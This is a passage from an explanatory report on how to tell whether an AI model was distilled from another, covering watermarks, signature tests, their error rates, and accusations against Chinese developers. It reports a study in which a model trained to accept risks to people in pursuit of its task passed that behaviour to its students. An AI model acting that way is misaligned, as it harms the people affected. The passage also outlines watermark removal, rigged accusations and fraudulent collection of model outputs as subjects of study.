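which they round up to 22 matches. In the distillation test, a student trained on 1,000 answers from a marked Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. When 5% of the answers, or 50, were about mathematics, 57 of its 100 conclusions matched. With higher shares the count levelled off at around 90. When none of the answers were about mathematics, the test found nothing, so an owner has to guess what a distiller will ask about. Five other fingerprinting methods failed at every share. The researchers did not train a student on a different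 teacher that happens to phrase its conclusions in a similar way.

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, plant invented facts instead. They write plausible passages about an entity that does not exist and add them to the training data, where a model can memorise them. They aim to help copyright holders trace the use of their texts. To use the same method, a company that sold a chatbot's answers would have to give customers false information.

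A developer may use a rival's model only to score its own model's answers and then train on the scores, so the student never sees text written by the teacher. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) shows that the scoring model can still pass on a mark, through coded preferences for certain forms of answer and certain ways of solving a problem. The mark also appeared on tasks other than those used to plant it, and the scoring model's owner could test for it with a controlled false positive rate.

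### Why a planted mark is stronger evidence

Unlike a signature, a keyed green list has a chance rate that the owner knows before testing any model. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the suspect's developer never used marked text, about a quarter of the suspect's tokens will be green, regardless of its model family or how much it sounds like the teacher, because the key had no influence on anything it learned. Xu and colleagues checked the equivalent claim for their own test on 100 unmarked students, and the false positive rate never exceeded the calculated p-value.

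Secrecy also matters, because a student's developer who does not have the key cannot easily tell which answers carry the mark or avoid the green tokens. To convince outsiders, the owner must also show that the key existed before the suspect model did. A score of 4.6 suggests that a student learned from marked answers, since a model that had not would reach it with only about two keys in a million. But an owner who tried half a million keys after the suspect's release could expect one to reach that score by chance. Depositing the key with a third party in advance would rule this out.

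Marks fixed in the weights or in sentence structure lack part of this advantage. Te Lintelo and colleagues use one list for all text, and Sun and colleagues use structures that people also write, so both groups had to measure how often innocent models and texts match by chance, as an investigator does with a signature.

Even a valid positive result shows only that marked text reached the student. Claude's watermark carries no information about the customer who received the text, so it cannot show which account collected the answers or rule out that the developer found them online. Text found online would probably be a small share of the training data, though, and without a log the 2024 tests needed a share of 5 to 10%. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* reports that marks can weaken in later training, and Pan and colleagues show that a determined developer can remove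 them.

### Only what the owner sold afterwards

A mark cannot reveal distillation from text that the developer sold before turning the mark on. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that Claude models launched in the EU on or after August 2, 2026 will mark their output from launch, and that the company plans to add the watermark to older models over the following months. Kimi K3 came out in July, so the watermark cannot help settle whether K3 learned from Claude. It also cannot help with most of the copying alleged in the US agencies' advisory.

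Developers can also keep training on answers they collected before the mark was added. A model trained in 2027 on unmarked Claude answers from 2025 will not learn a preference for green tokens from them, so Claude's owner would have to trace the model through Claude's unplanned habits.

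## Does the signature survive later training?

A teacher's unplanned habits can identify it as the source of a student's training only if they survive the student's later training. After fine-tuning a model on a teacher's answers, developers usually continue with preference training and reinforcement learning, and once they publish the weights, other groups train the model further. Most of the tests described so far examined students that had just finished learning from their teacher, so the success rates may not hold for released models.

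### Twelve descendants of two distilled models

DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models are useful for checking whether the signature survives, because DeepSeek named their teacher, R1, and many groups have since trained the models further and published the results. Jang and colleagues collected twelve of these descendants, five from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven from a 7-billion-parameter one. Ten had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training that used no more of R1's text. The other two were trained on R1's answers again, which makes them easier to trace.

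The researchers used 200 prompts from each of two collections of mathematics problems, OpenMathInstruct and s1, and two collections of everyday requests, OASST1 and Dolly. Each method had to choose the teacher from ten candidates, including several Claude models, o1 and o3. SCOUT compared the grammatical patterns in the answers, and DistillDetect measured how much better a descendant predicted each candidate's text than an earlier version did. The table shows how many of the twelve descendants each method traced to R1.

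| Method | OpenMathInstruct | s1 | OASST1 | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DistillDetect, version before distillation as reference | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| DistillDetect, distilled version as reference | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Template classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral as judge | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Solar as judge | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

SCOUT also traced the two distilled models to R1, and it attributed the two Qwen models from before the distillation to a candidate other than R1. With only five randomly chosen prompts, it traced an average of 10.7 descendants on OpenMathInstruct and 11.7 on Dolly.

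DistillDetect did as well on mathematics when its reference was the Qwen model from before the distillation. When the reference had already learned from R1, the score mainly reflected the later training. This could happen if the reference is a released model's immediate parent.

On everyday requests, every method except SCOUT failed for most descendants, and SCOUT's success there depended on its corrections. Without calibration against the other candidates, it traced two descendants on OASST1 and one on Dolly. Without filtering out the patterns that all candidates share, it traced one on OASST1 and three on Dolly. When it dropped 25% of the patterns instead of the usual 15%, it also traced only one on OASST1. On mathematics, SCOUT traced all twelve descendants at every filter setting from 0 to 50%.

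The perfect score is also limited in scope, because all twelve descendants come from only two distillations by one developer. SCOUT had to name a teacher for every model, including the two undistilled ones. It did not name R1 for either, but it could not answer that they had no teacher.

The result also depends on which other models are considered as possible teachers. Jang and colleagues audited seven public students of R1, then added the other six students to each one's candidates. SCOUT picked R1 for all seven at first, but for only one after the candidates were added. DistillDetect, which uses the students' versions from before distillation, still picked R1 for six. An auditor who has only a model's answers may therefore be able to tell that the model is related to R1 without being able to show that R1 was its teacher.

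### Thirteen training histories

The audit compared finished models, so it could not show when the signature appeared or whether it faded during training. Jang and colleagues therefore followed thirteen models whose developers had published a version after each stage.

| Main teacher | Students | Training after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | OLMo 3 (two sizes), Skywork-OR1, AceReason | Reinforcement learning, after preference training for OLMo 3 |
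| GPT-4o | OLMo 2 (three sizes), OLMoE | Preference training, then reinforcement learning |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Sky-T1 (two sizes) | Preference training for the larger; reinforcement learning and more fine-tuning for the smaller |
| GLM-4.6 | DeepDive (two sizes) | Reinforcement learning |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Merlinite | Reinforcement learning |

For each version, they computed how far the known teacher led the other twelve candidates on SCOUT's scaled score Z, where lower means closer:

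lead = average over the other candidates of [Z(other candidate) − Z(teacher)]

They then subtracted the teacher's lead before distillation. Suppose the teacher starts at 0.1 and the others average −0.1, so its lead is −0.2. If the teacher later scores −0.9 and the others average 0.2, its lead is 1.1 and the shift towards the teacher is 1.3.

The shift was positive in all 68 measurements on the two mathematics collections, 26 of them from versions released directly after distillation and 42 from 21 later versions. It was also positive for all twelve descendants of R1's students. On OpenMathInstruct, seven of the twelve were closer to R1 than the distilled models they came from, as were three on s1, so later training sometimes strengthened the resemblance.

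A positive shift is weaker evidence than a correct verdict because a model can move towards its teacher while remaining closer to another candidate. A student of R1 would probably also move towards QwQ-32B-Preview, since both write long, exploratory reasoning. Measuring the shift also required knowing the teacher and having the version of the model from before distillation. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, all five teachers had visible reasoning, and no later training stage introduced a new teacher.

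### When a second teacher follows the first

In another experiment, Jang and colleagues took 18 small student models, each trained on answers from GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or Qwen-3-8B. They fine-tuned each student separately on 800 answers from each of the other two teachers, giving 36 cases. As a control, they also fine-tuned each student on 800 more answers from its original teacher.

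SCOUT identified the second teacher in 16 of the 36 cases after 5% of the second round, in 29 after 10%, in 33 after 15% (120 answers), and in all 36 from 25% onward. Its result never changed for the controls, so additional training alone does not explain the switch.

The new name was correct, since the student had learned from that model too, but the verdict left out the first teacher. The researchers therefore removed the second teacher from the pool, leaving three candidates, and tested whether SCOUT could still find the first. They ran another 18 cases with 1,000 answers in the second round. SCOUT ranked the first teacher highest in all 18 cases after 2% of the round and in 15 after 5%. By the end it did so in only 6, the number expected from guessing, and in the other 12 it ranked a model that had never taught the student highest.

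Other methods gave results similar to SCOUT's. In the same 18 cases, with the second teacher still in the pool, the template classifier identified it in every case by the end. DistillDetect identified it in 14, even with a reference from before both rounds. Where the second teacher generally produced stronger students than the first, median accuracy rose by 14 percentage points on each of two sets of mathematics problems. Where it produced weaker ones, accuracy fell by 11 points on one set and 14 on the other. This suggests that the students had largely come to resemble the second teacher. The researchers did not train comparison students on the second teacher alone, so it is unclear how much ability from the first remained.

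An auditor should therefore treat the name that SCOUT returns as the teacher whose influence currently dominates, which may be only the latest of several. These students had 3 to 4 billion parameters and had learned from about 1,000 answers in the first round. Training on millions of a teacher's answers might produce a more durable signature, but the experiment did not test that.

### Why reinforcement learning may preserve more

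Reinforcement learning scores text that the student wrote itself, so it does not teach the student another model's phrasing. It also seems to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods at similar performance on a new task. Reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better because it tended to find the solution whose probabilities were closest to the original model's, while supervised fine-tuning could end up arbitrarily far from them. The paper measured abilities rather than writing habits, so this is only a possible explanation for why those habits survive.

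Planted marks follow the same pattern. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained students on watermarked mathematical reasoning, then continued training them on unmarked data. Their test computes how the weights of a small fixed model would change if it trained on a suspect's answers. It then checks whether that change is closer to the one caused by the teacher's text under the real key than to those under 999 decoy keys.

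At a 5% false positive rate, the test detected every student after further reinforcement learning. It detected only 3% after supervised fine-tuning on general reasoning text, which is no better than chance, and 33% after fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics. These figures are for a watermark that depends on one preceding token, the easiest kind to detect. An older text-only test, which counts the tokens that the watermark favours, did better after fine-tuning but detected only 39% of students fine-tuned on general reasoning text and 63% of those fine-tuned on multilingual mathematics.

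Although the mark had faded from the students' answers, it was still in their weights. When Chang and colleagues ran the students on the marked text they had trained on, a test of their token probabilities caught 92% after further training on the general reasoning data and 99% after further training on the multilingual mathematics. An outside auditor would rarely have the marked text needed for this test.

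In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) studied whether a model's behaviour survives in students trained on its answers. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in order to complete its task and another to avoid them. Both copies and the unmodified model then answered ordinary science questions, and Tang and Yen trained smaller students on the correct answers. In tests that set a business goal against someone's safety, a Qwen2.5-7B student of the risk-accepting copy avoided harm 31% of the time, compared with 46% for a student of the unmodified model.

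Preference training for safety raised these figures to 39% and 52%, leaving most of the difference. For students built on IBM's Granite model, the difference narrowed from 17 points to 7 but remained statistically significant. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data unexpectedly lowered the rates for all four students to 8% or less. The differences almost vanished, but rates that low leave little room for a difference.

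### The limit for any test of outputs

A better method might recover a first teacher that SCOUT misses, but Jang and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every test using only outputs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model learned from R1 and then GPT-OSS, or only from GPT-OSS. Let P₁ be the probability distribution over the sets of answers the auditor could receive under the first history, and P₂ the distribution under the second, with the same prompts and settings. The total variation distance (TV) between P₁ and P₂ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if P₁ and P₂ are identical and 1 if no set of answers could come from both histories.

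Balanced accuracy is the average of the auditor's success rates under the two histories, so guessing gives 50%. The limit is

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

To prove it, let A be all the sets of answers for which the auditor says "first history". The auditor is right with probability P₁(A) under the first history and 1 − P₂(A) under the second. The average is

½ P₁(A) + ½ (1 − P₂(A)) = ½ + ½ (P₁(A) − P₂(A))

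By definition, P₁(A) − P₂(A) cannot exceed TV, which gives the limit.

If TV is 0.2, no auditor can exceed 60% accuracy. The proof also shows that the power can exceed the false positive rate by at most 0.2, so an auditor who wants to accuse only 1% of the models that never learned from R1 can catch at most 21% of those that did. The same limit applies to telling human writing from AI writing. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives it as a minimum error rate of ½(1 − TV), which is 40% when TV is 0.2.

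TV has to be measured over the full set of answers the auditor collects, because the distributions of whole sets can differ much more than those of single answers. Suppose a phrase appears in 40% of answers under one history and 60% under the other, and the answers are otherwise alike. With one answer, TV is 0.2 and the auditor can be right at most 60% of the time. With 100 independent answers, the auditor can check whether the phrase appears more or fewer than 50 times and be right about 98% of the time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows more generally that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows, unless the two distributions are identical.

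The limit therefore matters most when later training removes almost all the differences, at least on the auditor's prompts. Jang and colleagues did not estimate TV for their students with two teachers, so they have not shown that this happened. SCOUT may have missed a difference that another test or set of prompts would reveal. If the answers are identical in distribution, the auditor needs other evidence, such as the weights, earlier versions of the model or the developer's records.

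### Several teachers at once

Developers can also mix answers from several teachers in one round of training. One public example is Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its instruction data included answers from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Jang and colleagues measured its shift towards each teacher separately. Both shifts were positive after the instruction training and in four later versions by other developers. One of the four had also trained on answers from GPT-4o-mini, which may have increased its resemblance to GPT-4o, but the other three had not.

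A student's writing can therefore show signs of two teachers, even if the student does not write word by word. But the researchers already knew both teachers and measured the shift towards each. SCOUT normally names at most one candidate. If two teachers had influenced a model about equally, their scores might be so close that SCOUT would abstain.

Liu and colleagues, who trace individual sentences to a teacher, had some success in checking a single candidate teacher. When they substituted gpt-oss-120b for R1, the real teacher, their method attributed fewer of the students' sentences to the teacher and more to the original student. They note that several teachers can influence a student in different ways, and they leave identifying which teacher contributed which ability to future work.

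### Answers that another model rewrote

If one model rewrites another's answers before a student model trains on them, Rawat and colleagues expect DistillDetect's result to depend on how much of the original style survives, but they leave the question for future work.

Tang and Yen provide some evidence that both the teacher and the model that paraphrases its answers can influence the student. They had three models paraphrase the answers of their Qwen3-32B teachers, then trained three kinds of student on each version. In all nine combinations, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than students of the risk-accepting one. But after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers, a Qwen2.5-7B student was 11 percentage points more likely to avoid harm than before if Granite had paraphrased them, and 10 points less likely if a Mistral model had.

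A small number of tokens may explain part of this. At about 2% of the positions in the original answers, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Excluding these positions from training removed 28% of the difference between the Qwen students and 64% of the difference between the Granite students, compared with excluding the same number of random positions. When Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, 63 to 66% of the words from these positions still marked a difference between the teachers.

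In these experiments, the researchers planted a behaviour and could see its effect by comparing students of two nearly identical teachers. The results do not show which model SCOUT or DistillDetect would name as the teacher of a student trained on rewritten answers.

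## How often would such a test accuse the wrong model?

A test for distillation can identify the wrong model as the teacher. Even when it identifies the right one, it can lead to a false accusation if the suspect model learned the teacher's habits from a public dataset and its developer never prompted the teacher. How often these errors happen depends on how often models resemble each other for innocent reasons, and researchers have measured some of those reasons better than others.

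### Resemblance without distillation

AI text on the web probably affects the most models, because any developer that trains on recent web pages picks some of it up. The best measurements are of the names models give themselves. The base version of OLMo-3-32B, which has had no fine-tuning, called itself GPT in about a quarter of its answers. The effect on style is less clear. When Rawat and colleagues looked for o1's special characters, three of their nine control models also tested positive. Web text is one possible cause, but the experiment could not distinguish it from others.

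Datasets that contain other models' answers are easier to trace, because developers often document them. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) used an AI agent to read the papers, dataset pages and code behind four well-documented releases. The agent listed every model and dataset that contributed to each release, then repeated the search for each one it listed. It found 1,060 links, in chains up to eight steps long, that a second AI model confirmed against the sources. Depending on the release, 75 to 82% of the links led outside the developer's own organisation. In a wider count of 1,654 links, 350 involved generating, filtering or otherwise processing training data, and only 28 involved inherited weights.

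The main text of the paper on DR Tulu, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), says that OpenAI's models generated the training data. An appendix also mentions data from ScholarQA, another Ai2 project whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. If a test identified Claude as a teacher of DR Tulu, someone who had read only the main text would wrongly call the result a false positive.

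A model can also pick up another model's output patterns indirectly. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super partly on mathematics problems with solutions from several models, including a Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Patterns in R1's outputs could have reached Nemotron this way without Nvidia querying R1.

A few models appear often in these chains. Among the models that wrote, filtered or judged training data, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct appears 70 times, DeepSeek-R1 43 times and GPT-4.1 32 times. Two unrelated developers can therefore easily share a teacher. The original developers didn't know about some of the links, so a company could honestly but wrongly deny that its model learned from another.

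Not every link would affect a kinship test. For instance, one of SmolLM3's links to Llama exists because a Llama model rated web pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings chose which pages to keep. That route added no text written by Llama to SmolLM3's training data. But the study covers only what developers have published, so the true number of links is higher.

A shared base model seems to cause less trouble, at least for tests of style. ATLAS distinguished two students by their teachers even though both started from Qwen3-8B. But a test can score an unrelated model higher than a related one, even when the related model was fine-tuned from the original's weights. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) compares four methods of recognising models built on Llama-3-8B. On one method, TRAP, a fine-tuned descendant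 of Llama-3-8B scored 0.50, while Vicuna-13B, which the paper classes as independent, scored 0.56. On two of the other three methods, at least one independent model also outscored the descendant.

### Have all models come to sound alike?

Models from different laboratories may also answer alike without any documented link between them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that such models often gave very similar answers to open-ended requests, sometimes with long identical passages. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites Wenger and Kenett's finding that language models' answers to standard creativity tasks resembled one another much more than people's did, even after the researchers allowed for differences in structure.

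How alarming this is depends on the baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that the original study compared its results with the similarity of answers to different prompts. But any two answers to the same prompt share a language, a topic and a register, whoever wrote them. Asked for a metaphor about time, one model may describe a river and another a thief. Pairs with ideas this different still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, where 1 means identical. A similarity of 0.75 between a suspect and a teacher would therefore be very weak evidence of distillation.

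A fairer comparison asks whether two models differ more than one model differs from itself. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) does this for 18 models and 300 open-ended questions, using the score

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within one model)

N is 1 if answers from different models are as alike as repeated answers from one model, and 0 if they are no more alike than random pairs of answers. For meaning, the distance was 0.895 between random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within one model, so N is about 0.91 and the models have nearly converged by that measure. But the distance between models was still 74% larger than the distance within one, and a test that pools hundreds of answers can detect a gap of that size.

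Convergence in meaning therefore undermines tests that compare the content of answers. It should do less harm to a test of grammar such as SCOUT, which also subtracts any similarity the candidates share. It is hard to show that the models converged independently, because many of them have probably learned from the same few teacher models.

### Adding relatives to the candidate pool

Shared ancestry can make a test much less reliable. Jang and colleagues tested R1's seven public students, adding the other six to the ten original candidates for each one. SCOUT failed, and so did at least one other method. The table shows how many of the seven suspects each method attributed to R1 with ten candidates and with sixteen.

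| Method | Ten candidates | Sixteen candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Template classifier | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral as judge | 6 | 1 |
| Solar as judge | 7 | 1 |
| SCOUT, raw distance only | 7 | 1 |
| SCOUT, complete | 7 | 1 |
| DistillDetect, version before distillation as reference | 7 | 6 |

Every method that used only the models' answers failed badly. SCOUT's calibration cannot be the only reason, because the raw distance failed just as badly. The most likely explanation is that R1's students write more like one another than like R1. DistillDetect still worked because it measures how the suspect has changed from its base model, and that change still pointed to R1.

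If a text-only test returns "R1", the source is therefore R1 or something that writes like it, which isn't enough to accuse a particular company. Suppose a test chooses among Claude, GPT and Gemini and returns Claude. The suspect's developer might have collected answers from Claude, trained on somebody else's collection of them, or trained on answers from Kimi K2.6, whose writing already resembles Claude's. To separate these cases, the accuser would have to add Kimi and other models close to Claude to the candidates, and the R1 experiment suggests that the test might then stop returning Claude. DistillDetect might still work, but only with the suspect's token probabilities and an earlier version of the suspect that had not learned from Claude.

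### What a positive result is worth

Even a good test result has to be weighed against how plausible the accusation was beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the adjustment:

odds after the test = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

In Rawat and colleagues' controlled experiment, DistillDetect detected the teacher of 13 of 19 students. When the true teacher was missing from both the pool and the students used to set the threshold, it identified a wrong model as the teacher for 5 of the 19. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds that the accusation is right by 13/5, or 2.6. This raises a 50% suspicion to 72% (odds of 1:1 become 2.6:1) and a 10% suspicion to 22% (1:9 becomes 2.6:9). A negative result multiplies the odds by 6/14, which lowers a 50% suspicion to 30%.

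The same calculation for text-only methods, using Jang and colleagues' results on mathematics students, gives similar answers.

| Method | Right teacher (of 19) | Wrong name after deletion (of 19) | Odds multiplied by | 50% becomes | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template classifier | 14 | 11 | 1.3 | 56% | 12% |
| Mistral as judge | 15 | 6 | 2.5 | 71% | 22% |
| Solar as judge | 15 | 4 | 3.8 | 79% | 29% |

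These figures somewhat understate how reliable the tests are for accusing one particular company, because they count every wrong name and not just the times a test wrongly names that company. If DistillDetect's five errors had been spread evenly over the three remaining candidates, a result naming one of them would multiply the odds that the accusation is right by about 7.8, raising a 10% suspicion to 46%. But the errors may well fall mostly on whichever candidate writes most like the missing teacher.

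SCOUT's record looks much better, since it traced 18 of 19 students and never named the wrong model. But 19 trials without a false accusation cannot rule out a false positive rate of almost 15%. At that rate, a positive result would multiply the odds by about 6.5, raising a prior probability of 10% to 42%. Including the 19 conversation students would bring the total to 38 trials without a false accusation and lower the upper limit to about 8%, if the trials were independent.

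The 38 trials are not independent, because both groups learned from the same three teachers. In Rawat and colleagues' experiment, four of the five wrong names came from students of one teacher, GPT-OSS. If errors depend mainly on which teacher is missing, the 38 trials carry little more information than three, and three trials without a false accusation are compatible with a false positive rate as high as 63%. Every suspect had learned from some teacher, so the trials provide little information about models that never learned from one.

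A tiny p-value does not prevent a false accusation, because it rules out only luck in the choice of prompts. In one of Jang and colleagues' tests with the true teacher removed from the candidates, DistillDetect ranked a wrong model first, and the p-value for that model's lead was about 10⁻⁸² after correction for the number of candidates.

The chance of a false accusation also grows with the number of suspects. A company that ran a test with a 5% false positive rate on 20 innocent rivals would have a 64% chance of accusing at least one. Running several tests on the same suspect helps less than it seems to, because the template classifier, SCOUT and the language-model judges all use the same answers and can make the same mistake. A model that sounds like Claude and calls itself Claude may also have picked up both traits from a single source, such as a public dataset.

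Raising the probability that a model is a distilled imitation from 10% to 95% requires multiplying the odds by 171. A test that catches 13 of 19 distilled models could do this only if it accused no more than about one innocent model in 250. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test about 750 independent innocent models with no false accusations.

### When the accuser cheats

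All of these error rates assume an honest accuser. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies dishonest accusers in disputes over image classifiers. The owner presents images to which its own model gives unusual labels that independently trained models should not give. A judge runs the suspect model on the images and counts the matching labels. The owner must register the images, with a timestamp, before the suspect model exists, which is meant to stop the owner from tailoring them to that model.

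Registration alone does not prevent false accusations. Small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and the same changes often work on other classifiers. A dishonest accuser can train a few independent models, alter images until those models also mislabel them, and register the altered images. Models trained later will probably make the same mistakes.

The judge must choose what match rate counts as copying. Setting the threshold at the highest rate among independent models makes false claims easy, while setting it at the lowest rate among known copies misses some stolen models. The judge can also average the two rates. For one of the six schemes that Liu and colleagues attacked, this average was 29% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and the false claim reached a 94% match rate against a model with a different design and different training images. With average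 thresholds, false claims succeeded against all six schemes on all three image collections. One target was the model behind Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, which the researchers could only query. Preparing 100 images took about 9 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the independent models.

Dataset inference, one of the six schemes, looks for traces of an owner's private images. When run honestly, it found no sign that Rekognition had learned from the researchers' face images and gave a score of 0 out of 100. With doctored images, the score was 99.9. Even without cheating, no threshold could separate copies from independent models on CIFAR-10, where one independent model scored 90 and the lowest-scoring real copy scored 73.

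*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attacked methods that compare two models' outputs directly, using images so easy that every competent model gives the same confident answer. On one collection of dog photographs, this cut the measured distance between unrelated models from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies averaged 0.108, so the unrelated models looked more closely related than the copies did.

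Similar attacks exist for language models. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on HuRef, a method that computes a fingerprint from a model's weights and an input. By choosing the input, the attackers made Qwen1.5-7B look like a relative of Llama2-7B without altering either model.

An accuser can bias a distillation test without doctoring images, because the accuser usually picks the prompts, the candidates and the threshold. The accuser could use prompts with only one sensible answer, which make all models look related, or leave out a candidate. SCOUT's centred score is the suspect's distance from a candidate minus the other candidates' average distance from it. Suppose the suspect is 0.45 from Claude and the other three candidates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 away. Their average is 0.4, so the suspect scores +0.05 and looks less like Claude than the others do on average. If the accuser drops the candidate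 at 0.2, the average rises to 0.5 and the score falls to −0.05, so the same suspect now looks unusually close to Claude.

### Rules that would make false accusations harder

The simplest protection is to fix the evidence before the dispute, which for a distillation test would mean registering the prompts, candidate pool, threshold and any secret key with a third party. Shao and colleagues go further and require the owner to commit to a specific target pattern that the suspect model's outputs must match, instead of accepting any close resemblance. In their experiments with classifiers, this blocked every false claim, produced no false alarms on independent models and recognised all the reused ones.

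Even with advance registration, a test can accuse the wrong model if the accuser can influence the suspect's training. *RAFP* (2025) describes an accuser who registers a secret prompt and response, then posts both on the web. A developer who collects web text may unknowingly train on them, and the model then gives the registered response. The paper recommends using longer fingerprints and thoroughly removing duplicate text from training data. A planted mark has the same weakness if its owner publishes enough marked text.

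A neutral tester can write the prompts itself so that the accuser can't choose favourable ones. The tester can also check the accuser's evidence against models it has trained independently, and reject the evidence if the test flags them too. Liu and colleagues add that an accuser who can file many claims could learn to avoid the tester's controls, so the tester should limit the number of claims or charge for them.

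For distillation, finding good controls is harder. The tester needs models that are as capable as the suspect and have never learned from the teacher, even through a public dataset. Given how many hidden links Adhikesaven and colleagues found in four unusually open releases, few recent models could be shown to qualify. If some controls had learned from the teacher, the tester would set the threshold too high and miss real distillers. If the controls have not learned from the teacher but are older and weaker than the suspect, the test may mistake a modern style for that particular teacher's.

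*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) acknowledges that someone could misuse its method to claim a model they do not own. It argues that a legal claim would normally need evidence beyond the model's outputs, such as training-data records, compute logs or electricity bills.

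## What evidence have accusers relied on, and would output evidence stand up?

The developer of a suspected imitation holds the training records and electricity bills, so accusers have had to rely on what they have. For the owner of a closed model, that is mainly usage logs, which record who sent which prompts and what the model answered. The main accusations against Chinese developers rest on these logs, on the identity of the accounts behind them, or on the word of government agencies. Claims based on a suspect model's outputs have come mostly from outsiders.

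### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI told reporters that it had seen some evidence of distillation, but did not publish it. OpenAI gave more detail on February 12, 2026, in a memo to the US House committee on China. In passages that The News quotes, OpenAI alleged that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked their source, and that employees had written code to collect answers for distillation. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI described some of the methods as "new, obfuscated".

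These allegations combine logs with account identity, and they concern what DeepSeek's employees did rather than how its models write. Methods that were new in 2026 are also better evidence about DeepSeek's next model than about R1, which was a year old by then.

### What Anthropic found in its logs

Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax.

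Anthropic had to establish that somebody was collecting training data, and then who it was. The sign of collection was hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of versions of one prompt about one valuable skill. Some prompts also made little sense for an ordinary customer to send. DeepSeek's, for example, gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it.

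Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

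This evidence is detailed, but Anthropic published descriptions and counts, not the records. Outsiders have to trust its attributions, which it made "with high confidence" but without giving an error rate.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusations to seven companies and reported far larger numbers, with totals for five of them.

| Company | Period counted in 2026 | Exchanges | What else Anthropic alleges |
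|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | Forwarded some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Forwarded some customers' requests and extracted hidden reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Had Claude clean up captured reasoning for training GLM models |
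| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |

Some of these allegations go beyond collecting answers. SenseTime, one of the two companies without a total, allegedly used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic's logs contain part of the training process, which is much closer to proof than a count of exchanges.

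### What governments have alleged

US officials have made broader claims and published less evidence for them. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo that singled out China among the foreign actors running distillation campaigns, according to ASIS. In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad). The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

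The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek and Moonshot each allegedly distilled, but provide no logs or output tests to support the lists. At least one list cannot be right as written. It names twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek kept updating its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have helped train the R1 that caused the original dispute.

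The charge against Kimi K3 has a similar weakness, because the published evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude is much stronger than the evidence that it trained on Claude Fable 5. A White House adviser accused Moonshot in July of distilling Fable 5 to build K3, and the agencies later wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for it. But Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot collecting answers mostly from Opus models. According to the report, only one distillation case involved a model of Fable's class, and the only attempts on Fable it describes are Zhipu's. The government may have other sources, and K3's habit of calling itself Claude would fit training on either Opus or Fable.

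### Claims based on the suspect's writing

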